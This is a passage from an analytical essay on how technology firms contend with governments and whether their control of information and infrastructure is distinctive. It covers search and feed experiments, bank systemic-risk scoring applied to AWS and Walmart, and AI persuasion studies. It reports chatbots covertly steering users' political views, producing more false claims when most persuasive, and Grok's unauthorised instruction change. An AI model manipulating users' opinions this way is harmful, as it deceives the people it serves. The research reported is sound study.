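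Much of the dispute about a veto concerns whether the government had alternatives. Hegseth himself told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers. A supplier's refusal is not a veto if the customer can buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch, and Lin noted that nobody disputed its right to switch. Anthropic's lawyer made the same argument in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

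The department had some reason to do more than end its own contract, because it also used Claude through other companies' products, such as Palantir's software. It could have told those companies not to use Claude in military work. The law behind the designation that Lin struck down allows a designation only if milder measures like this are not reasonably available, and the department's records did not show which ones it had considered. Replacing Claude would still have taken time. The government called Anthropic an unacceptable risk but wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six more months, which suggests that the military depended on Claude in the short run.

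### What decided the outcomes

A government has more leverage over a company when its market is large. Meta could give up news in Canada, a country of about 40 million people, at little cost, but few companies would willingly lose the Chinese or American market. In Brazil, X had more than 20 million users to lose. But market size does not explain why Meta paid in Australia and not in Canada. Australia could offer not to apply its law to Facebook, whereas Canada's law applied automatically but let Meta legally avoid it by dropping news. Meta may also have decided by 2023 that paying would encourage other countries to ask for money.

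A government also has more leverage over a firm whose people and property are within its reach. Ant had nearly all its business in China and could not plausibly threaten to leave. X closed its Brazilian office, but Moraes could still reach a related company's bank accounts. Anthropic, like Ant, is based in the country whose government it defied, so Hegseth could threaten most of its business. A foreign government could have done little more than refuse to buy Claude.

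Substitute services can help either the firm or the government. Many Brazilians moved to rival networks while X was blocked, which made the block easier for the court to sustain and more worrying for X. TikTok's users could switch to Instagram and YouTube, but enough of them wanted to keep TikTok that enforcing the ban became politically awkward.

Independent courts mostly limited what governments could do. American judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020, and in 2026 Judge Lin stopped the measures that would have hurt Anthropic most. Ant, by contrast, had no realistic prospect of suing Chinese regulators. Independent courts did not always help the firm, however. In Brazil a judge led the campaign against X, and five Supreme Court judges unanimously upheld his block, so Musk could not end it by winning over the president. The US Supreme Court upheld the law Congress had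 passed against TikTok, and the app survived the deadline because the president chose not to enforce it.

Six cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters, particularly since they tend to occur together. China had a huge market, nearly all of Ant's assets and no independent courts, and any one of the three might have been enough to make Ant give way. The comparison still suggests that "firms against states" is too broad a category, since Meta's ability to outlast Canada is weak evidence of how it would fare against the United States.

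### The clashes that never happen

Public clashes are an unrepresentative sample of dealings between firms and governments. They leave out the times when a firm obeyed quietly and the times when a government decided not to ask.

Anthropic privately gave up most of its restrictions on military use before the dispute over the last two became public. In January 2026, Hegseth instructed that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" term, and he told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether those suppliers yielded to pressure or simply had no objection. The laboratories also reportedly paused code-breaking research at the NSA's request, which became public only because unnamed sources told reporters.

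Governments' retreats are even harder to count. Most of the 96 telegraph bills and resolutions in Congress failed, but they left a record. A minister who sees what happened in Canada may never draft a law at all, and nobody can then say whether the minister feared Meta or just thought the law was a bad idea. Sometimes a firm's home government applies the pressure. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology firms after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and the firms did not have to threaten anything themselves.

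Leaving out cases of quiet obedience makes firms look stronger than they are, while leaving out abandoned laws makes them look weaker, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Open clashes are also more likely when each side thinks it might win, since a side that expects to lose can usually save money by conceding early. The cases that newspapers report therefore probably include too many close contests. Lobbying disclosures and companies' reports of government requests to remove content provide some of the missing evidence, but no register lists the laws that officials decided not to propose.

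## Does private control over information pose a distinct problem?

When Meta blocked news on Facebook in Canada, the block also covered news about the block. Canadians could still read about it elsewhere, but a firm that their government was trying to regulate had closed one of the places where many of them would have seen the story. Some critics think this makes technology firms' power different in kind from that of other large companies. Their argument runs as follows:

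1. Citizens correct abuses of power by learning about them, discussing them and voting.
2. A few firms control much of what people find, see and say.
3. These firms can change what people see selectively, for some users or topics only, and without anyone noticing.
4. They can therefore weaken the means by which the public would correct them, which a steelmaker or a retailer cannot do.

Farmers and shippers brought the railways under control largely by complaining and voting, but companies also face checks that need no public campaign. Government lawyers, for example, brought the case that broke up AT&T without a mass movement demanding it. A firm that hid its misconduct from every voter would still have to worry about prosecutors and competitors, though politicians rarely fight a popular company for long without public support.

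The claim about concentration is strongest for search. Epstein (2016), in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, puts Google's share at about 90% in most countries. Half of American adults get news from social media at least sometimes, but those platforms belong to several companies whose owners often dislike each other, and a story that embarrasses Meta can spread freely on X.

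An article in Social Europe extends the argument to a retailer, Amazon, and traces the company's power over workers, sellers and governments to its control of the information its services produce. But while knowing what every seller charges gives Amazon an advantage over sellers, it does little to keep voters from hearing about the company.

### Search rankings and voting reminders

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), Epstein and Robertson tested whether the order of search results can change how people vote. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The Americans read short descriptions of two candidates for prime minister of Australia and then researched them on a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same pages, but some saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, and others saw those favouring her opponent. The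 Indian participants were choosing between candidates in their own country's 2014 election.

Biased search rankings increased the number of people who supported the promoted candidate by 20% or more, so if 50 people in 100 preferred her before searching, at least 60 did afterwards. Only 0.5% of people in the Indian experiment showed any awareness of the bias. Noticing it may not help much. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a close replication of the experiment, found that 8.6% of people in a large American sample recognised the bias, and that they shifted further than the rest.

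These effects are probably larger than a search engine could achieve in a real campaign. Most Americans know almost nothing about Australian politicians. The participants also had only one source and answered right after using it. Voters in a national election have usually heard of the candidates and have months to hear other views.

A firm can also influence who votes. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports a test of this on Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Two of the researchers worked at the company. About 60 million users saw a message that encouraged them to vote and showed pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People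 who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message, while the message without faces had no effect.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, 60,000 of them directly and 280,000 through close friends of the people who saw it. The direct effect could plausibly range from almost zero to 0.7 percentage points, but Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 and again found a significant rise in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

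Facebook showed the 2010 message to nearly all its adult American users, whatever their politics. If it had shown the message only to people who leaned towards one party, it could have raised that party's turnout without other users noticing that they had missed anything. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* tested reminders in a simulated Facebook feed. Of 267 people who saw them, the number who had heard of a coming special election rose from 55 to 131, compared with a rise from 44 to 50 in a control group of the same size. The experiment recorded what people knew and intended, but not whether they voted.

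### A close election

Smithsonian Magazine illustrates how much a small shift could matter with a case based on Epstein and Robertson's results. In it, 80% of voters are online, 10% are undecided and search results can sway 25% of the undecided. In an election with ten million voters, 800,000 people would be both online and undecided. If they would otherwise have split evenly, each candidate would get 400,000 of their votes. A ranking that raises one candidate's support among them by 25% gives her 500,000 votes and leaves her opponent with 300,000. Her lead of 200,000 is 2% of all votes.

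If the effect outside the laboratory were only a tenth as large, she would get 410,000 of these votes and her opponent 390,000, a lead of 20,000, or 0.2% of all votes. Few national elections are that close, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

The example assumes that every undecided voter who is online searches for the candidates, that the opponent cannot respond, and that the firm knows beforehand how small the margin will be. In an election as close as Florida's, a badly designed ballot or a rainy afternoon could also change the winner. Being able to tip a very close election is real power, but far less than being able to choose who governs.

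### What feeds do to opinions

The largest experiments on social media feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, run jointly by Meta's researchers and outside academics. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, some saw posts in chronological order and the others kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

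*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that reduced how much 23,377 Facebook users saw from sources that shared their politics. Those sources made up 36% of what they saw, compared with 54% for the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person in the middle of the range past about 5% of the population. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises a third experiment, which removed reshared posts from people's feeds. They saw much less news from untrustworthy sources, but their beliefs did not measurably change.

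In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that switching an algorithm off might come too late, because users would already be following the accounts it had recommended. X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks on a feed chosen at random. About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed.

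| Change in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Views Ukraine's president negatively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm off produced no statistically significant changes. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching it on moved people's answers 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction across all the questions on policy and current events combined. The algorithmic feed showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological one, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if those users later returned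 to the chronological feed.

The results from Facebook and X conflict less than they seem to. Neither algorithm changed people's party loyalty or their hostility towards the other side, and an effect of 0.12 is close to the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could have detected. The X result also depends on people who had deliberately avoided the algorithm, who may react to it differently from other users.

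In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing people fewer posts with anti-democratic attitudes and partisan hostility made them feel warmer towards the other party, and showing them more made them feel colder. According to The Decoder, the change was about as large as what normally occurs in the United States over three years. X could make the same adjustment for all its users.

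The X researchers told PsyPost (2026) that their effects were small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people use these feeds for years. That is a reason not to dismiss the effects, but they might level off or fade, so multiplying the seven-week figure would not reliably estimate their long-term size.

### Has a firm actually done it?

Epstein claims that Google "has already been determining the outcomes" of at least a quarter of the world's national elections. The experiments he cites do not support this. They show that a biased ranking can sway undecided people in a laboratory, but he would also need to show that Google's rankings favoured a candidate in those elections and swayed enough voters to determine the outcome.

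The X experiment comes closer because it measured how the company's real algorithm affected real users. It does not establish that anyone at X intended the effect. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already promoted right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company, and an algorithm that rewards engagement could favour one side by accident. The effect on users is the same whether or not it was intended. Intent is also hard to prove, because a company that discovers an accidental bias can keep it without giving any order.

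The clearest evidence of deliberate change comes from Meta. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the 2020 election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during this period. Meta later withdrew the measures, and some employees said it did so to increase growth. Many people would approve of the changes, but the changes show that a company can quickly alter what much of a country reads, and that the public may learn most of the details late or never.

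None of this is evidence that firms have hidden criticism of themselves, though such evidence would support the argument most. The experiments measured opinions about parties, candidates and wars. They did not test whether a platform could keep its users from hearing about an investigation into it, which would be hard to study without the company's help. The best-known cases of firms using their reach in their own disputes were public. In January 2012 Google covered its logo with a black bar and asked Americans to oppose a bill on online piracy. Millions signed its petition, and Congress dropped the bill. Because Google campaigned openly for its own interests, its opponents could see what it was doing.

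### Press owners

Newspaper owners used their papers for political ends long before social networks existed. In 1931 the British politician Stanley Baldwin accused two of them of wanting "power without responsibility". Broadcasters have had measurable effects too. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns whose cable systems carried Fox News by 2000 with similar towns whose systems did not. They found that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. It is not obvious that a platform could have a larger effect.

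Defenders of the argument reply that anyone can buy and read a newspaper, its rivals can quote and answer it, and a historian can read it a century later. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* argues that search results and feeds are different because they vanish after the user has seen them and leave no record, and because the people they disadvantage cannot counteract them. A candidate who gets bad coverage in one paper can advertise in another, but she may not know that a search engine has moved her website to the second page of results.

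This difference matters, but it is smaller than critics suggest. Western Union's pact with the Associated Press was also nearly invisible to readers, and a newspaper that ignores a story leaves no record of its reasons either. Platforms are new mostly in that they can show different things to different people. If a newspaper printed one front page for Democrats and another for Republicans, somebody would soon compare the two, but platform users seldom compare their feeds and expect them to differ when they do.

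### Small effects and other sources

A more sceptical reply is that the measured effects are too small to worry about. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* notes that political misinformation is a tiny part of what circulates on social media. For the median American Facebook user in 2020, politics and news each made up about 7% of what they saw. People also hear about politics from television, friends and websites, and many users who got Facebook's chronological feed spent more time on other platforms.

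This is a good answer to Epstein, and to anyone who thinks a platform could turn a country against its will. It is weaker when a small effect would be enough, as in deciding a close vote or keeping a complaint from becoming a scandal. Having several sources also helps most with topics people already know to look for, because they won't search for a story they have never heard of.

### State control

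Others accept that the power is real but think it would be more dangerous in a government's hands. Meta can remove a post, but it cannot arrest the person who wrote it. A state that controls both the news and the police can do much more to escape correction, as China shows by censoring online criticism of the Communist Party. This is a strong reason not to nationalise a search engine.

Concentrating control over information in private hands adds to the danger of state censorship, because a censor who once had to visit hundreds of printers may now need to pressure only two companies. In September 2021 Russian officials threatened to prosecute local staff of Apple and Google, and both companies removed an app that told voters which candidates were most likely to beat the ruling party's candidates. A government can, however, require a platform to disclose how it ranks posts without deciding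 what the ranking should be.

### Can outsiders check?

If outsiders could reliably detect manipulation, firms would have much less power to hide it. The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues and the browser extension built by Piccardi and colleagues both show that researchers can learn a good deal without a company's permission. But the X experiment relied mostly on users' reports that they had kept to their assigned feed, and the browser extension could not reach phone apps.

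Working with a company gives researchers better data but less independence. Meta could not block the results of the 2020 studies, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the work rigorous but said that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". The 63 emergency changes also took place during the experiments. Bagchi and colleagues think these changes may largely explain why Facebook's algorithm was reported to limit untrustworthy content better than a chronological feed. They point out that platforms do not announce even major changes to their algorithms, although researchers register their plans in advance. A company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed for a few months.

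Researchers have also lost some access to data. X ended free access for researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking which posts were spreading, in 2024. In the European Union, however, the Digital Services Act has allowed approved researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms since October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right to request data helps only if researchers already suspect something and the company keeps the relevant records.

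### When one answer replaces a list

An AI assistant writes a single answer, and the user may never see what it left out, whereas a search engine user who distrusts the top result can try another. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on the survey question.

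*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* placed an answer box above biased search results for 213 people and gave another 208 only the results. People with the box opened 3.4 pages on average, compared with 4.3 for those without it. Votes shifted slightly more with the box (49% against 44%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four disputed topics. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position, compared with people who saw no summary.

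AI assistants can also change people's political opinions through argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults, each of whom discussed one of 707 political issues with a model that tried to persuade them. A conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale on average, and more than a third of the effect remained in a follow-up a month later. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive settings also tended to produce more false ones.

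*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports similar experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found larger effects than those of typical political advertising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of a person's messages.

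Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and they had a reason to keep talking to it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a case closer to what critics fear, in which a chatbot covertly tried to influence people who were using it for their own purposes. The effect after eight weeks was statistically significant but small. This suggests that the main obstacle is limited exposure, because most people seldom ask an assistant about politics, and a chatbot that kept raising the subject would reveal that it was trying to influence them. Secrecy also seems to matter. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT persuaded people less if they had first read that it was politically biased.

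The ability to persuade is also not confined to a few firms. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o by training a second model to pick its best replies. A political party could do the same, but it could not easily get an audience of hundreds of millions who already bring their questions to one assistant and do not expect it to campaign.

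So far, outsiders have found only a slight slant in ordinary use. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same questions from their own accounts. With memory of past conversations switched on, ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. When asked for voting advice, it recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers. A slant towards what each user already believes may be bad for debate, but it does not serve one candidate or protect OpenAI. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports less reassuring results, including chatbots giving wrong facts about voting and recommending candidates. But *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) finds that a summary can be less partisan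 than the article it replaces.

Assistants are easier to check than feeds in one respect, because anyone can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. Clumsy interference also gets noticed. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users spotted this within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

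A change made through training is harder to trace. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. OpenAI had changed something in the model's training, and outsiders could measure the result but not see what had changed.

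## If size is the problem, why single out technology firms?

In 2026 Amazon became the company with the highest revenue in the world, ending Walmart's twelve-year run at the top (Fortune, 2026). State Grid, the American health insurer UnitedHealth and Saudi Aramco came next. Few people ever called Walmart a rival of nation states, and critics of the argument against technology firms ask why Amazon's size should alarm anyone if Walmart's did not.

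### The objection

BlackRock, the largest asset manager, managed about $14 trillion of other people's money at the end of 2025, and it votes at the annual meetings of most large American companies, including technology firms. Nvidia, despite its high market value, ranks only 28th by revenue on Fortune's list. If size alone threatens self-government, then large retailers, insurers and banks threaten it too. Critics who single out technology firms therefore need a reason other than size.

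In *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2020) finds it unclear how much of the call for action responds to real harm to competition, and how much to size, personal animus or perceived political power. He adds that being very large is not in itself grounds for condemning a firm under American antitrust law.

He also doubts that the firms belong together. Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google are all very large, and much of their operating technology is digital, but they use different inputs, sell mostly different products and deal with customers in different ways. The firms have even less in common once the group includes Nvidia, which designs chips and sells most of them to a small number of data-centre owners, or AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power from other firms in the group. Unlike a rule for airlines, a rule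 for "technology firms" cannot assume that the firms it covers work in roughly the same way.

Other large firms may draw less alarm because governments already regulate or own them, which would weaken part of the objection. The biggest banks face stricter rules than almost any technology firm, regulators set or approve electricity prices in many countries, and the Chinese state owns State Grid. Walmart is a better example for the critics, since it has no special regulator and still causes little alarm.

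### Is the power overstated?

Some critics go further and deny that technology firms have unusual power. In February 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, published *The Tech Oligarchy That Isn't*. The paper argues that smartphones overtook Microsoft, that Apple shares the phone market with Android, that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube, and that 80% of retail sales still take place in physical shops. It describes the technology executives at President Trump's inauguration as supplicants, and argues that if they had captured the government, administrations of both parties would not keep suing their companies.

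ITIF has a financial interest in the subject. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX among donors of more than $10,000 in the past financial year. Walmart, Visa and the American railways' trade association also gave, so the donors include firms from both sides of the comparison. The funding is a reason to check ITIF's claims, some of which are better supported than others.

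The claim about Meta has done best in court. In November 2025 a federal court ruled that Meta does not have a monopoly. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) describes the evidence, which included changes in app use when some apps became unavailable. When Facebook and Instagram went down in October 2021, use of TikTok and YouTube rose more than use of other apps. When TikTok went offline for about half a day in January 2025, Facebook and Instagram gained the largest shares of the time people had spent on it. Indians also used Meta's apps much more after their government banned TikTok in 2020.

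The claim about Google has fared worse. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failures in three attempts by American enforcers to break up a large technology company, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come. Two of those cases were against Google, and in both, judges found an illegal monopoly but refused to break up the company. Google's appeal in the search case is still pending. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others.

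ITIF also cites an estimate by *The Economist* that the big technology firms make up just over 3% of the American economy, whereas John D. Rockefeller's fortune alone equalled 1.5% of GDP in 1937. This compares a stock of wealth with a yearly flow, and Elon Musk's fortune also passed 1.5% of GDP in late 2025. More importantly, anyone who denies that a firm's size proves its power cannot use the 3% figure to prove that these firms are harmless. Starlink accounts for a tiny part of American output, but Ukraine's army could not easily fight without it.

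A later ITIF report, *Tip of the Iceberg* (Aka, 2025), calculates that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft spent $227 billion on research and development in 2024, more than the US government's non-defence research budget and more than most countries spend in total. Aka concludes that American security depends on these firms and that policy should avoid weakening them. This is in tension with the first report, but the two are consistent if "power" means power over prices, since a firm can face rivals in every market and still do things that no government could quickly replace. The comparison with states, however, is mostly about the power that comes from doing such things.

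### Three replies, five awkward firms

People who still want to single out some or all technology firms usually give one of three reasons: the firms control access that others need, they are harder to do without than other firms, or they reach across many sectors at once. Five quite different firms show how well each reason works.

| Firm | Controls access others need? | Hard to do without? | Reaches many sectors? |
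|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, a payment network | Yes, between shops and cardholders | Yes for a shop; a state can build a substitute | Serves nearly all of them with one service |
| Cargill, a grain trader | Only where it owns the nearest elevator or port | Mostly no | Food and farming, mainly |
| Saudi Aramco, a state oil company | Little | Yes in the short run | Sells to nearly all of them, works in one |
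| Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider | Yes | Yes in the short run; disputed after that | Yes |
| Nvidia, a chip designer | Only by choosing who gets scarce chips | Yes for new chips; installed ones keep working | Many users of one main product |

**Control of access.** A commentary from IMD, a Swiss business school, argues that corporate power used to come from size but now comes from being a gatekeeper, a firm that connects groups with no other way to reach each other. Its examples include two firms that relied on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Netflix runs most of its computing there, and the social network Parler went offline for more than a month after AWS cut it off. The commentary contrasts Amazon with Walmart, which it considers big but not a gatekeeper.

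This describes Visa at least as well as Amazon. In December 2010 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables, although no court had ordered them to. It also describes Walmart. Procter & Gamble, which makes Pampers and Gillette razors, gets about 16% of its sales from Walmart, and a small manufacturer that loses its place on Walmart's shelves may have no comparable way to reach American shoppers. The description fits Cargill in some farming districts, much as it fit the owners of Chicago's grain elevators in 1877. It mostly doesn't fit Nvidia, which sells a product and has little say over who may use its chips once a customer has them.

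One argument for singling out technology firms is that they are hard to do without, and the usual example is cloud computing. *Fragile Giants* (Barnett 2023) makes the fullest case against this argument. Barnett, a law professor whose research project had support from the International Center for Law and Economics, points out how often leading platforms have fallen. News Corporation paid $580 million for the social network MySpace in 2005 and sold it for $35 million in 2011. AOL, Nokia and BlackBerry also lost their leading positions. In cloud computing, he argues, customers anticipate the risk of lock-in and spread their work over several providers or keep some of it on their own machines.

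He treated a fall of more than two-thirds in Meta's market value during 2022 as a sign of weakness, but the shares had recovered all of it by early 2024. His point about the cloud is stronger, since Microsoft and Google have taken business from Amazon. But a company that keeps its payroll with Amazon and its email with Microsoft depends on both, and may not be able to run either one on the other's machines. The British finding that fewer than 1% of customers switch each year suggests that few find switching easy. Competition can also take years to displace a firm, as it did with MySpace, which is too slow to help a hospital whose provider cuts it off today.

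The other firms also differ in how quickly they can be replaced. Cargill stopped exporting Russian grain in July 2023, but other traders took over and Russia still exported a record amount of wheat over the following year. Aramco is much harder to replace. When drones hit its plant at Abqaiq in September 2019, the world lost about 5% of its oil supply and prices rose by around 15% in a day, although Aramco repaired most of the damage within weeks. Visa falls between the two. It left Russia in 2022, but Russians could keep using their Visa cards at home because the central bank had moved domestic payments to its own system seven years earlier.

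So the dependence reply covers oil companies, and electricity suppliers even more clearly. Its proponents should probably accept that, since most governments already own or regulate those firms. A bigger problem for them is that the reply leaves out the firms critics complain about most. Evidence from the Meta trial shows that people who lose one social network find another within hours, so these firms are among the easiest to leave, at least for someone who only wants to watch videos. A shop that has built up its customers on Instagram would find leaving harder.

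One reason given for singling out technology firms is their reach across sectors. Aka provides good evidence for this, though to argue the opposite. The five firms have projects in drug discovery, farming, nuclear energy, driverless cars, undersea cables and defence. But a firm can enter a sector without gaining power in it. Amazon's devices division lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, and Barnett notes that Google failed in both online shopping and travel.

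The reply also conflates owning businesses in many sectors with supplying something that every sector needs. The first description fits Berkshire Hathaway, which owns a railway, insurers, power companies and a maker of chocolates, but not Visa or Nvidia. The second fits Visa and Nvidia, but also Aramco and State Grid. The reply is stronger if it is limited to firms whose position in one market could give them a hold over a rival in another. Netflix, for example, rents computers from Amazon, which competes with it in video. Berkshire's railway gives it no similar hold over rival chocolate makers. This kind of hold was the reason for separating railways from coal mines in 1906, and it depends more on the particular pair of businesses than on how many sectors the owner is in.

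Aramco also shows why it is hard to treat large companies as a single group. In 1973 American oil companies still owned three-quarters of it, but the Saudi government already had the power to withhold its oil, and Aramco carried out the government's embargo against the United States.

### How regulators score the largest banks

If each reply picks out only some of the firms, a rule could select firms by what they do rather than by industry. Bank regulators have done something similar within one industry. In 2011, after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, began to publish a list of banks whose failure would damage the world economy. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that the latest list, from 25 November, has 29 banks, with JPMorgan Chase alone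 in the highest occupied group.

The method is in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*. It scores each bank in five categories, which count equally:

- size, meaning the bank's total exposures;
- cross-border activity, meaning its claims and debts abroad;
- interconnectedness, meaning what it owes to and is owed by other financial firms, and the securities it has issued;
- substitutability, meaning its share of services such as payments and the safekeeping of securities;
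- complexity, meaning holdings such as derivatives that would make it slow to wind up.

A bank's score on each measure is its share of the total for a sample of at least 75 large banks, multiplied by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total scores 300. A bank might score 300 for size, 200 for cross-border activity, 250 for interconnectedness, 600 for substitutability and 150 for complexity. The Committee caps substitutability at 500, so the five scores add up to 1,400 and average 280. Banks that average above 130 go on the list, which is divided into groups 100 points wide, so this bank falls in the second group. According to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), banks in that group must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of their risk-weighted assets, compared with 1% in the first group and 2% in the third. Banks on the list also face closer supervision and rules to make them easier to wind up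 (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

Size counts for only a fifth of the score, and supervisors can add a bank below the cut-off if they have strong evidence that the score misses something. The score measures how much harm a bank's failure would do, regardless of how likely that failure is or who controls the bank. Five of the 29 banks belong mainly to the Chinese state. *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores* (Mok, 2026) reports that Chinese banks' combined score has now passed that of American banks, but this doesn't mean that private power has grown in China.

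### A cloud provider and a retailer on the same scale

The scheme cannot transfer directly to other industries, but a rough attempt to apply it to AWS and Walmart shows which of its parts matter. Size can be measured as a share of the combined revenue of the world's 500 largest companies, which Fortune puts at $43.1 trillion. Walmart's $713 billion is 1.65% of that, and AWS's $129 billion is 0.3%. For substitutability, AWS has about 29% of the world cloud market, and Walmart has about 2.4% of world retail sales, if those total roughly $30 trillion. The other three categories have no comparable figures, so the calculation assumes each firm scores the same on them as on size.

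| Category | AWS | Walmart |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 30 | 165 |
| Substitutability | 2,900, capped at 500 | 240 |
| Cross-border activity, interconnectedness and complexity | 30 each | 165 each |
| Average | 124 | 180 |

Walmart ranks as the more important firm, the opposite of what most people worried about infrastructure would expect. The ranking matters more here than the cut-off of 130, because that cut-off suits a sample of 75 banks with an average score of about 133, while the average among 500 companies would be 20.

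The cap explains the result. Without it, AWS would score 604 and Walmart would still score 180. The Basel Committee introduced the cap because substitutability was affecting the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and safekeeping more than it had intended. But the main concern about a cloud provider is that it is hard to replace, so a regulator that copied the bank scheme unchanged would discard most of the information it needs. The definition of the market has little effect on the capped score. Barnett would include companies' own servers in the market, but AWS's share would have to fall from 29% to below 5% before its score changed.

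Interconnectedness needs a different measure too. Bank regulators measure it in money because a failed bank harms others through unpaid debts. By that standard Walmart is extremely well connected, since it buys most of what it sells from suppliers that would suffer badly if it stopped buying. A cloud failure harms others by halting their work, and what they pay for the computers is a poor guide to the value of that work. A better measure would be which essential services stop within a day and how long each would need to move elsewhere. The AWS fault of October 2025 disrupted banks within hours. If Walmart closed for a day, most Americans would shop somewhere else, although those in some rural counties would have a long drive.

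European financial supervisors already use a test closer to this one. In November 2025 they named 19 companies as critical technology suppliers to banks and insurers, based partly on how many financial firms rely on them and how easily those firms could replace them. The list leaves out Apple, Meta and Nvidia but includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the data company Bloomberg, and several telephone and consulting firms.

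Regulators designed the bank scheme to deal with bank failures, which extra capital makes less likely. Even with better indicators, it would not stop a healthy firm from deliberately cutting off a customer, as AWS did with Parler. The score can measure how much damage a refusal would do, but preventing one takes a duty to serve or a right of appeal.

### How far the objection succeeds

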